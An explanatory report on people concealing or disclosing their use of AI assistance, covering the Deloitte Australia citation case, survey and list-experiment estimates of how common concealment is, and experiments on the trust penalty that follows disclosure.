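# Hiding AI Assistance and Resisting Disclosure Rules: Public Norms, Evidence and Consequences

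## What it means to conceal or disclose AI assistance

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text, images or computer code on request, and many people use them for work that they then present under their own names. AI assistance means any such use, from proofreading a letter to drafting a whole book. Some people mention the help, while others conceal it by leaving it out, presenting the output as their own, or denying that they used AI when asked. The term concealment does not by itself imply wrongdoing here, because it covers both an employee who breaks a signed promise and one who never thought a grammar check worth mentioning. Employers, schools, journals, platforms and states have set disclosure mandates, which require people to declare AI use, and some AI companies now place marks in their systems' output that can reveal its origin. Some users oppose the rules, the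 marks or both.

This report covers people who hide their use of AI, not chatbots that pose as human. A customer who mistakes a chatbot for a human agent is wrong about who they are talking to. When someone hides AI assistance, a real and usually identifiable person is behind the work, and the reader is wrong about how that person made it.

AI use at work is common enough for its disclosure or concealment to matter. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a tracking survey of US employees, 53% said in August 2026 that they used AI in their job at least a few times a year. Fewer used it often, with 32% using it at least a few times a week and 16% using it daily, though daily use reached 24% in professional services and 44% in technology. Gallup draws its panel by random sampling, which makes these figures more reliable than most in this area, but employees report their own use, and someone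 who hides it from a manager may also hide it from a pollster. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, found that workplace users most often turn to AI for writing, research and problem-solving.

### A consultant, a chatbot and a client

Suppose a client pays a consultant for a report, and the consultant drafts it with a chatbot. This example involves nearly every distinction in the subject, and a similar case occurred in Australia in 2025.

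Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of people on welfare payments. After the government published the report in July, Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book attributed to a colleague. He told reporters the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report also contained other invented references and a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

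The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released the correspondence that followed under freedom-of-information law, in *Documents released under FOI*. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte staff had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, which the firm later conceded had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, wrote in September that Deloitte had apologised for the mistakes straight away but had never told the department that AI had caused them. She noted that the firm acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she asked it to refund the final instalment of A$97,587, which it agreed to do.

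### Omission, passing off and false denial

The consultant can conceal her use of the chatbot in three ways. She can send the report without mentioning the chatbot, which is omission. She can put her name to paragraphs the chatbot wrote and accept the client's praise for them, which is passing off. Or she can answer no when the client asks whether she used AI, which is false denial.

Omission and passing off are easily confused because they often occur together. A report normally has an author's name on the cover, so silence about who drafted the text already amounts to a claim of authorship. But a consultant who doesn't mention that a chatbot checked her arithmetic is only omitting something, since the chatbot wrote none of the text. Survey reporting blurs this distinction. KPMG and the University of Melbourne (2025) listed 51% of Australian employees under the heading "presented AI-generated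 content as their own". HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*, a trade-press account of the same research, described the 51% as people who were not transparent about their AI use or avoided revealing it. The consultant would fit HRD's description but not the original heading.

People can pass off AI text as their own without believing they wrote it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people used GPT-3, an early language model, to produce personal messages such as holiday postcards. Participants tended not to regard themselves as the owners or authors of the model's text, but they refrained from naming the AI when they published it. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. The studies show that public bylines can differ from private beliefs about authorship,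 but because postcards are low-stakes and the studies predate the first journal policies on crediting AI, they do not show how large the difference would be in a consulting firm.

False denial is the hardest of these to establish from outside, because it requires showing that the person did use AI. Boles (2026), in *Do you have a guilty AI secret?*, mentions the writer Jamir Nazir, who denies allegations made in May 2026 that a machine wrote his prize-winning short story. A truthful writer and a lying one would both deny it, and the story alone gives a reader little evidence either way.

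People also sometimes fail to disclose AI use without deciding to deceive anyone. Boles describes a project by Sarah Newman of metaLAB at Harvard, who sets out a wooden box at conferences and invites people to drop in anonymous confessions about AI. One person admitted to writing official policy language with AI "without necessarily disclosing"; another had written a whole book that way. Newman's explanation is that people do not know the rules. The confessions do not show how common the behaviour is, but the word "necessarily" probably reflects the way many people think about disclosure. In the Australian case, the released letters do not establish whether Deloitte's staff chose to keep quiet about the citations or never considered that the policy applied to them.

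### How AI use comes to light

If the consultant herself tells the client that she used AI, that is self-disclosure. If a person like Rudge or an AI-text detector reveals it, that is exposure. A detector is software that estimates from style alone whether a machine wrote a passage, and it is sometimes wrong. The third route is a mark in the output itself, such as a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that the AI system places in its text as it generates it and that a matching tool can find later.

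Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, a guide for people who design and write websites, makes similar distinctions. It uses "disclosure" only for statements that people can read, and separates proactive disclosures, which the creator adds, from third-party ones. One example of a proactive disclosure is a note from the Texas news station KXAN explaining that its journalists gathered the facts and AI helped convert the article into another format. The third-party example is a Google Docs label on part of a document that reads, "This section resembles AI text." The KXAN note reports what the staff knew they had done, whereas the Google label is an inference from the look of the prose. Watermarks don't count as disclosures under the guide's definition because nobody can see them without a tool. They belong to the wider category of provenance, which is information about where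 content came from and how it was made.

Readers may care more about who reveals AI use, and when, than about the use itself. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment on the type and timing of disclosure with 997 people, found no significant loss of credibility when the byline of a news story credited AI from the start. When readers learned only later that AI use had been concealed, they trusted both the story and its source less. The results are preliminary, and late disclosure only roughly approximates exposure, in which an outsider reveals the AI use. Still, they are a reason to treat self-disclosure and exposure separately when asking how AI use affects a person's standing. The disclosure penalty is the drop in trust, rated competence or reward that follows when people say they used AI. The consultant deciding whether to disclose weighs that penalty against the harm she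 would suffer from exposure, multiplied by her estimate of the chance of getting caught.

### Process, product and degree

A consultant might use a chatbot to find sources, test an argument or sort interview notes, and then write every sentence herself. If she tells her client this, she is disclosing the process. She might instead do the research unaided and have the chatbot write it up, in which case telling the client that a machine composed the text is disclosing the product.

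Some rules already treat these separately. The *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of a journal hosted by Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia asks authors to describe writing help in the acknowledgments, and AI used for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. Disclosure in the methods section helps readers judge whether the findings hold up, while disclosure in the acknowledgments is about credit. A watermark gives information only about the product. If the consultant takes ideas from the chatbot but writes her own sentences, her report contains no watermarked text, however much the chatbot contributed to the thinking.

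When Deloitte eventually disclosed its AI use to the department, in a letter of 26 September, it covered only the technical work. The firm said it had updated the report's methodology sections to record the AI tools the department had approved in advance. It also listed corrected footnotes and a revised summary of the court case, but did not mention AI in connection with either, although the use of AI in the text had probably caused the trouble.

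Both process and product help come in degrees, which a yes-or-no declaration doesn't show. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) describes the statement "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" as "often true but weak". The consultant could honestly write it whether the chatbot had fixed her commas or come up with her recommendations. Xexéo wants authors to distinguish correction, rewriting, generation of new text and conceptual support, paragraph by paragraph if necessary, and to record separately how a human reviewed the result. The separate record matters because the type of AI help doesn't determine how carefully it was reviewed. An author may check a chatbot-written passage line by line but build a passage of her own on a chatbot's idea that nobody checked. The obvious objection is that such detailed disclosure creates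 a lot of paperwork. Xexéo cites Resnik and Hosseini, who argue that disclosure should depend on whether the AI use was intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work, and that some uses need no mention.

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, tested which differences of degree people care about. They gave each of 727 US adults a short description of a situation in which someone writes with AI and no rule forbids it, cast the participant as either the reader or the writer, and asked whether disclosure was necessary, yes or no. The descriptions varied in four respects:

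- replaceability: whether the writer could have produced comparable work without AI
- effort: how much work the writer put in
- intentionality: how purposefully the writer steered the AI
- directness: how far the AI's own words went into the final text

Among readers, near-verbatim use of AI text multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 2.6. The odds fell by roughly half if the writer could have done the work without AI, and by about 70% if the writer had steered the AI closely. Effort made no detectable difference, which weakens the argument that spending a long time on prompts justifies not disclosing AI use.

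The study's main result is that writers had about 80% lower odds than readers of thinking disclosure necessary. The statistical model lets this gap vary with how the writer used AI, and the 80% figure applies to a writer at the low end of all four measures of use, which includes letting the AI lead. If that writer instead directs the AI closely, the gap almost disappears, mainly because readers are then less likely to think disclosure necessary. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about work the AI led, which the client most wants disclosed and the consultant is not much inclined to think needs disclosing. Participants were responding to imagined situations, and a consultant with a real fee at stake may well be less forthcoming.

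The wording of a disclosure also implies how much AI was used, whether or not the writer intends it to. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes research in which people found messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". That gives the consultant a motive to pick the mildest word she can defend, and "assisted" can describe almost any amount of AI use.

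### Ghostwriters, editors and secretaries

Unacknowledged help is much older than chatbots. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?*, traces the word "ghostwriting" to a 1908 newspaper article and describes a late-19th-century sculptor who went to court over a claim that his assistant had made his sculptures. The judge held that an artist could honestly take some mechanical help, but that beyond a certain threshold it became dishonest, and had the sculptor make a bust on the spot to prove his skill. By custom, the threshold differs between trades. The US Office of Research Integrity treats ghostwritten student essays and medical papers as unacceptable, allows that speechwriters may be an exception, and accepts heavy editing of a doctoral thesis if the student acknowledges it in full. It observes that some students don't, partly because the acknowledgment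 could suggest that they lack the expected skills, which is the same disclosure penalty that applies to AI help.

The comparison with ghostwriting fails because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for its work. A ghostwriter agrees to the arrangement, gets paid and, according to Anderson, typically signs a warranty that the work is original. When errors surface, the named author can therefore blame the ghostwriter, and some have. If the consultant used a chatbot and the footnotes turn out to be invented, the client can hold only the consultant to account.

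### The forms resistance takes

People can oppose disclosure rules quietly or in public. Quiet non-compliance, such as a consultant leaving a required AI declaration blank, seems to be the most common form and is the hardest to count. Voss (2026) objects publicly in *The Evaluation Penalty*, an opinion piece on a personal blog, using the example of a professor whose secretary corrected and partly wrote the lectures he was applauded for. Voss argues that people should judge the result rather than the tool, and that an organisation that punishes honesty about AI will only get secrecy. However, Voss accepts outright bans on entering customer data and genuine secrets into outside tools.

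The remaining forms are more specific. If the maker of her chatbot starts to watermark its text, the consultant can cancel her subscription and switch to a service that doesn't. She can also keep using the chatbot and remove the watermark, for instance by rewording the text until the watermark's detector no longer finds it. Or she can bring a legal challenge against the rule itself or a penalty imposed on her under it.

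Resisting disclosure rules and concealing AI use overlap only in part. A consultant can state on the first page of a report exactly what the chatbot did and still campaign against a law that would require her to disclose it. Another may have no objection to her firm's disclosure rule but break it every week because she is busy or fears what the client would think. Her firm will usually count her as compliant, while the open objector is easy to find and argue with.

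## How many people hide their AI use, and how well surveys can tell

Employers usually can't see who ignores a disclosure rule, so nearly all the evidence on how common concealment is comes from surveys. Their published figures range from about a fifth of workers to almost two-thirds. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in how pollsters worded their questions and whom they asked.

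### Four surveys of workers

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. They questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries, but the workplace figures come only from the more than 32,000 employees among them (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Slack's *The Fall 2024 Workforce Index Shows Executives and Employees Investing in AI* (2024) covers desk workers in 15 countries. WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through other software, has surveyed US workers about AI three years running. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the latest results in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed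 a worse habit*. Atlassian, which makes project-management software, surveyed US knowledge workers in the spring of 2026.

| Survey | Fieldwork and sample | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025; over 32,000 employees, 47 countries | Has avoided revealing AI use at work; has presented AI content as own | Over half, usually quoted as 57% |
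| Slack | August 2024; 17,372 desk workers, 15 countries | Would be uncomfortable telling a manager about AI use on at least one of 11 tasks | 48% |
| WalkMe, in Lichtenberg | Published August 2026; 2,037 working US adults | Admits passing off AI-generated work as own | 32.5%, down from 48.7% in 2025 |
| Atlassian | April to May 2026; 1,006 US knowledge workers | Is transparent about AI use with manager and peers | Nearly 80% |

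All four surveys have a commercial sponsor. KPMG helped to fund the Melbourne study, though the university team ran it independently, and the other three are vendors' own surveys. Slack hired the research firm Qualtrics, which did not target Slack's customers, but Slack's advice to managers with uneasy staff includes setting up a Slack channel for sharing AI tips. Lichtenberg observes that WalkMe sells a fix for the gap shown in its data. The numbers may still be right, but a sponsor chooses the questions and which answer goes in the headline. Neither Slack nor Atlassian describes drawing a random sample, as Gallup does for its panel.

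Slack's 48% is the share of people who would be uncomfortable admitting to a manager that they had used AI for at least one of 11 common tasks, from writing messages to writing code. It includes people who would be uncomfortable about only one task, and people who had never used AI but would be uncomfortable admitting it if they had. Slack put adoption at about a third of desk workers in 2024, so most had never used AI. Slack also found that people who were comfortable telling a manager were 67% more likely to have used AI at work than people who weren't. These figures imply that only about 12% of desk workers had both used AI at work and felt uncomfortable about admitting it, and some of those may have told their managers anyway. Salesforce, Slack's parent company, nevertheless put the result under a heading about workers hiding AI use and changed "would be uncomfortable" to "are uncomfortable".

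Gillespie and colleagues asked people, including students, how often they had avoided revealing their use of AI tools and, separately, how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own. The usual headline figure combines the two acts, as it did for Australia, and includes people who answered "rarely". Among students who use AI, 75% had at some time avoided revealing it, but 19% had done so only rarely, which leaves 56% who did it sometimes or more often. Excluding those who answered "rarely" also lowers the share who had presented AI content as their own from 64% to 45%.

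The verb tense affects how the result reads. The study's executive summary describes employees who "avoid revealing" their AI use, which suggests a habit. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* uses "have avoided revealing", which is closer to the survey question. An employee who once failed to mention a chatbot-written email counts the same in this percentage as one who always hides their AI use.

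WalkMe asked about passing off AI work as one's own, and its figure is the only one of the four with an earlier figure for comparison. The 16-point drop is too large to be due to chance in a survey of about 2,000 people, and the share who had pretended to know about AI in a meeting fell similarly, from 45.2% to 28.3%. Workers may have become more open. WalkMe says they "are becoming more comfortable", but comfort could lower the figure even if people's behavior stayed the same. Someone who no longer sees anything odd in handing over a chatbot's draft may stop thinking of it as passing off, and will then truthfully answer no.

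Atlassian's figure seems to contradict all the others. Nearly 80% of its respondents said they were entirely transparent about AI with managers and peers (the same write-up elsewhere gives "roughly 3 in 4"). The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* cites a survey by ResumeBuilder, a maker of CV software, in which nearly 63% of workers had never told their managers that AI was doing part of their job. The difference is partly due to who answered. In Atlassian's sample, 94% used AI at work, while Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 44% of all employed US adults use it for work. People whose colleagues nearly all use AI have less to hide, although Atlassian's experiment that spring found that colleagues still rate people lower for mentioning it.

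People can also be open about using AI in general but keep quiet about using it for a particular document. The consultant who drafts a client's report with a chatbot may tell her manager and her team that she uses it most days, which makes her transparent by Atlassian's measure. If she sends the client two chatbot-written paragraphs under her own name, she has avoided revealing AI use by the Melbourne measure and passed off AI work as her own by WalkMe's. If she would rather her manager didn't know she used AI for one particular task, she belongs in Slack's 48%. All four surveys could have included her and recorded her answers correctly.

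Some academic studies measure intention instead. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) surveyed students in higher education, using statements such as "I intend to conceal my use of AI tools in coursework". The average score for these statements was 3.67, compared with 3.05 for statements about feeling that other people support one's AI use. Such averages can help explain who wants to conceal their AI use and why, but they can't be converted into a percentage of students who do.

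### Asking people about their peers

Better wording doesn't help if people answer falsely. People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias, and this is a worry when a survey asks about something they already hide. Researchers have therefore looked for hidden AI use by comparing what people say about themselves with another figure.

Comparing surveys of workers and employers is a poor way to measure hidden AI use. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, worker surveys suggested that 35% to 40% of US workers used AI on the job, while the main survey of firms put adoption at only 5% to 7% of businesses. The paper attributes this gap mostly to the design of the surveys, after considering whether workers were using AI without their employers' knowledge.

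Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 students at the University of Chicago whether and how often they used AI, then asked the same questions about other students. This is a form of indirect questioning, based on the idea that students who are ashamed of using AI will deny it but have no reason to protect anyone else. About 60% said they used AI themselves, against about 90% for their peers. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said that students typically put their peers' use at four or five days a week, while the most common answer about themselves was zero to one.

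According to the University of Chicago's account of the study, both questions concern the same population, so the two percentages should agree on average. But that depends on what the students estimated. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, 90% said they believed that the average student on campus uses AI. Suppose that 60 of every 100 students use it, and that all 100 know this. If asked whether the average student uses AI, all 100 can truthfully say yes, because most students do. The results would then be 60% for students' own use and 100% for the average student's, although nobody had lied or been mistaken. This objection applies less to the answers about days per week, because a typical student's own answer should roughly match what students say about a typical student.

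To explain the gap, the researchers showed the results to a separate online sample of 98 undergraduates. Most attributed it to shame, because admitting to AI use meant admitting that one was lazy or couldn't do the coursework alone. Some mentioned fear of punishment. Ling and colleagues concluded that social desirability bias was a key cause of the gap. Imas said in the interview that, if pressed for a single number, he would put real use at 90%.

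Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, a possibility the researchers themselves raise. One of the 98 thought that a small group of students relied on AI for coursework and gave everyone else the impression that most did. The Hechinger Report points out that the same gap is common in research on alcohol, drugs and casual sex, where students often overestimate how much their peers do. Imas supports his own estimate by saying that he can see ChatGPT open on students' laptops from the back of his lecture room, but students see those laptops too and may infer too much from them. The 98 explanations don't settle the matter either, because they are students' theories about other students, not evidence of what anyone did.

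The Melbourne study found a similar gap, which shows how asking students about others can mislead. Of the students who used AI, 56% said they had used it in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 84% had seen or heard of other students doing so. A whole class can see one careless student, so the 84% would be possible even if very few students misused AI. However, when asked directly in the same winter as the Chicago survey, only 8% of students in the Melbourne study said they did not use AI in their studies at all. This suggests that a true rate of AI use near 90% in Chicago is at least plausible.

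Some researchers treat the gap between students' reported AI use and their estimates of their peers' use as a measure of dishonesty. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) calls this gap an "underreporting index". If students overestimate their peers' use, the index will rise whenever AI becomes more visible on campus, even if everyone reports their own use honestly.

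### The list experiment

A list experiment asks people about themselves but lets them answer without revealing anything in particular. Researchers divide people at random into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements. The other gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I have handed in AI-written work as my own". People report only how many of the statements are true of them, never which ones. The researchers then calculate:

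**estimated share = mean count with the sensitive item − mean count without it**

Suppose people given the shorter list report 1.8 true statements on average, and people given the longer list report 2.1. Because the lists were assigned at random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. The sensitive statement, which appears only on the longer list, adds one to the count of each person for whom it is true. The difference of 0.3 therefore means that it is true of about 30% of the group, but an answer of "2" doesn't reveal whether it is true of the person who gave it.

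This method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the harmless ones. If all the harmless statements are true of a respondent, admitting to the sensitive one gives the maximum count, which reveals the answer. Researchers therefore include one harmless statement that almost everyone will accept and another that almost everyone will reject.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. The harmless statements covered things such as having received a top mark or planning to attend summer courses, and the sensitive one was about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT. Students said that an average of 1.821 statements applied to them when the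 list left out the sensitive one, and 2.058 when it was included. The difference of 0.237 implies that an estimated 23.7% had cheated. When the students who had received the short list were asked directly, only 9.6% said they had. Students thus seem to have falsely denied more than half of the cheating when asked directly, even though a survey is the setting where telling the truth carries the least risk.

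The same students were quite willing to admit an intention to cheat with ChatGPT in future. The estimate was 21.6% by list experiment and 22.5% by direct question. Strangely, more than twice as many students openly admitted to this intention as to having already cheated. The university's rules may explain the difference, since a first offence meant failing the subject and a repeated one could mean expulsion, but intending to cheat carried no penalty.

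List experiments protect privacy, but their estimates are much less precise because the harmless statements add random variation to every count. Based on the standard error that Nguyen and Goto report, the true share of cheats could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, and the gap between the two methods is only just statistically significant. Estimates for smaller groups are even less reliable. For women in their first two years, the published differences imply that about minus 10% cheated, which is impossible, so the study's contrasts between men and women in different years deserve little weight. The 2023 figures are also dated, since many students had barely tried a chatbot at the time.

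*The Social Desirability Atlas*, a 2025 review of research on social desirability bias, warns that methods designed to reduce the bias can backfire by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive. For example, a student who has to count statements instead of answering yes or no may well wonder what the researchers are trying to find out.

### Survey answers and chat logs

Nguyen and Goto had no record of what their students had done. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) came closer to one in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, a study of workers on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Most researchers who recruit there want to know what a human thinks, so a participant who submits an opinion from ChatGPT may spoil the data. Earlier estimates of how often this happens ranged from 0% to 35% and typically came from a single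 study or type of task.

In July 2026 the team surveyed 2,500 workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. It asked 504 of them directly whether the statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study" was true, and 11.3% said it was. The other 1,996 took part in a double list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true, not which ones. Each person saw two lists of three harmless statements, with the sensitive statement added to one of the lists. Everyone therefore served as a comparison for one list and a test case for the other, which makes better use of the sample. For each list, the team estimated AI use from the difference in average counts between people who saw the sensitive statement and people who didn't. The two estimates averaged 14.2%. The margin of error was about three points for the direct figure and more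 than four for the indirect one, so the team found no clear evidence that anonymity had made people more forthcoming.

The chat logs came from a separate group of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier project. The team matched the times of their chats with Prolific's records of when they started and finished each task. The team then used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer in the chats that overlapped with a task. By this measure, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once between December 2022 and February 2026. But they had used it on only 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and the rate did not rise over that period. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

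The 11%, 14% and 68% figures for AI use on the platform are shares of people, while the 1% is a share of submissions. The donors made about 1,750 submissions each on average, so a worker who asked ChatGPT for help once in three years counts toward the 68% but hardly affects the 1%. The survey figures come from a general sample that includes people who seldom open ChatGPT, whereas the donors were all regular users. The survey statement also covers any AI tool, but the logs contain only ChatGPT, so the 1% leaves out any help from the other AI services that three-quarters of the donors used more than once a month.

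But differences between the samples don't fully explain the gap. In a follow-up with 500 of the people surveyed, 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as the donors had, then at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes, three times the result of the list experiment. Errors by the AI model may explain some of the difference. Its classifications matched a human checker's on 88 of 100 test tasks, and a single false alarm among 1,750 submissions is enough to count someone as an AI user. Forgetting is another likely cause. A person who asked ChatGPT about one question in 2023 may not remember it, or may not think of it as help with completing a study. Although a list experiment protects people from embarrassment, it can't correct for either problem.

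The 1% figure could be too low or too high. Everyone in the log study had agreed to hand over their chats, and workers who rely heavily on ChatGPT against the rules had good reason to refuse. The team found, somewhat reassuringly, that donors who later declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. The rate for the platform could also be lower than 1%, because Prolific workers generally use ChatGPT less than the donors do.

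The team could rarely tell whether an assisted submission broke a study's rules, because it seldom knew what the instructions had said about AI. It could confirm a ban in 61 cases, where the prohibition was visible in the workers' own exchanges with ChatGPT. One of those workers withdrew the submission, and the researchers running the studies approved and paid for the other 60. They probably did not notice the AI use, since researchers approve nearly all submissions (99.7% of unassisted ones and 99.6% of assisted ones). Prolific offers an optional detector for AI help, but it checks only open-ended answers, and about half of the assisted submissions involved multiple-choice questions, ratings or other fixed-form answers. The confirmed cases are too few to show how often workers defy a ban.

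### Expecting disclosure from other people

In a survey by Use.AI, a company that sells access to several AI models through a single interface, 46% of adults said they would not reveal AI's part in work presented under their own name, and 54% said other people should disclose AI use for equivalent tasks. The company surveyed 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and Latin America and published the results on 30 July 2026. TechRadar reported an apparent double standard in August, rounding the 46% up to "half" in its headline, *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*. The Next Web notes that Use.AI's press release gave neither the sampling method nor a margin of error, and that the company has a commercial interest in making AI use seem normal.

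Even if both percentages are accurate, they don't show that anyone holds a double standard. Because they add up to 100%, the 54% who want disclosure could all disclose their own AI use, and the 46% who would stay silent could all accept silence from others. It is also possible that all of the 46% expect others to disclose. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing how many people gave both answers, which neither TechRadar nor The Next Web reports.

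The gap between writers and readers in Fang, Wen and Lee's experiment is better evidence for a double standard. The experiment assigned roles at random, so the gap came from the role and not from differences between the people in each group. Both groups also judged the same situations, which makes it harder to argue that writers had a milder use of AI in mind.

People who hide their AI use may fear that others will judge them as they would judge others. In a separate Use.AI survey of 12,657 people, which Cooperative Agency publicised, 35% said they would think less of a colleague, classmate or creator if they found out AI had helped with certain work, while 62% said using AI for editing, brainstorming or research should count as normal digital literacy.

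Many people also seem to believe that they have nothing to disclose. In the survey of 7,200 adults, 69% said that AI-generated work was their own if they had given the instructions and approved the final version, 74% if they had revised it, and 71% if they took responsibility for its accuracy. Someone who thinks this way can put their name to a chatbot's report and sincerely tell WalkMe that they have never passed off AI work as their own.

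## How people are judged when they say they used AI

Surveys such as Use.AI's can record whether people say they would think less of a colleague who had used AI, but people often mispredict their own reactions, so researchers prefer to observe them. In the usual experiment, all participants see the same piece of work, and researchers vary only what they tell them about how it was made. Some participants read that the maker used AI, while others read that the maker worked alone or had another kind of help, or read nothing about how the work was made. Everyone then rates the maker or the work. Because participants are assigned to these groups at random, a difference in average ratings that is too large to be due to chance must come from the statement about AI.

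Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) reports a small experiment with 94 people. Participants imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. One group then saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the other saw a spinning loading symbol and no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was about 15% lower in the group that saw the ChatGPT disclosure (2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group).

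Percentages like this depend on how the researchers numbered their scale. On a scale that starts at 1, a fall from 5 to 4 is 20%, but if the same scale started at 0, the fall would be from 4 to 3, or 25%. Researchers therefore also divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. For the warehouse letter, disclosure lowered trust by 0.46 standard deviations.

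### Trust and legitimacy

*The Transparency Dilemma*, published a year earlier by the same two University of Arizona researchers, reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Disclosing AI use reduced trust in every one, according to the university's own account (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI to grade. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The university chose these figures as examples, so they are not an average of all 13 experiments.

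The grading experiment had a third group, whose teacher had used a teaching assistant. According to an online summary by Glessmer (2025), students trusted the teacher who used AI less than the one who used an assistant or the one who mentioned no help, so a general dislike of teachers who delegate grading can't explain the penalty. People also trusted a human who disclosed AI help even less than an AI system that did the same task by itself, so distrust of software alone doesn't explain it either.

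Schilke and Reimann attribute this to legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for their role. Grading is proper for a professor or for a program built to do it, but when a professor grades with a program, students can no longer tell whose judgment they are getting.

Trust declined even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Schilke and Reimann found this loss of trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, which suggests that a disclosure mandate won't protect people who admit to using AI. A mandate removes the suspicion that a person had some special reason for disclosing, but the audience still learns that the person used AI.

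People were trusted less when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Schilke told Ober that being exposed was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". Being open about AI use may therefore gain people some trust, but less than they lose by using AI.

In the warehouse study, Schilke and Reimann split legitimacy into three perceptions: typicality (whether people normally do such work this way), commitment (whether the person puts in effort and takes responsibility) and authenticity (whether the work reflects the person's own judgment). Disclosure lowered all three. The statistics fit a sequence in which people see AI use as unusual, which makes them doubt the person's commitment and authenticity and therefore trust the person less. But the researchers acknowledge that this order remains a theory, because they measured the perceptions without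 manipulating them one at a time.

Their supporting interviews are weaker evidence. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says that she now shortlists job applicants with ChatGPT. They then gave the respondents a definition of each kind of legitimacy and asked how her disclosure might violate it. The answers about moral legitimacy were mostly about authenticity, but the definition mentioned actions that are "the right things to do and sincere", which probably prompted people to write about sincerity. Only 76 of the 130 had any concern about the social appropriateness of what she had said, and the analysis covers only those 76. That may be the more telling result, because an average drop in trust can hide many people who don't mind at all.

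### Laziness, competence and what the work proves

In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) offer a simpler explanation, that AI users look lazy. Reif had spoken to employees at several organisations who hesitated to use AI because of what colleagues might think, even though they had no complaint about its output. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, the team based its prediction on earlier research on asking for help, in which observers tended to attribute a request for help to a weakness in the person, even when the situation called for it.

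The team ran four experiments with 4,439 people and registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and other people did judge AI users that way. An earlier poster of the research, Reif, Larrick and Soll's *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that raters considered employees who had help from AI lazier, less diligent and less competent than both employees who had help from another source and employees who had no help. The other sources included colleagues and ordinary software, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a podcast from the researchers' own school, the Fuqua School of Business.

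Another of the experiments gave participants a hiring task and an incentive to choose the candidate they thought best. Participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. This result deserves more weight than most in this area, because questionnaires give raters no such incentive.

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review the same piece of Python code and told some of them that the engineer who produced it had used AI. Reviewers who believed AI had helped rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger when the engineer was a woman or an older worker.

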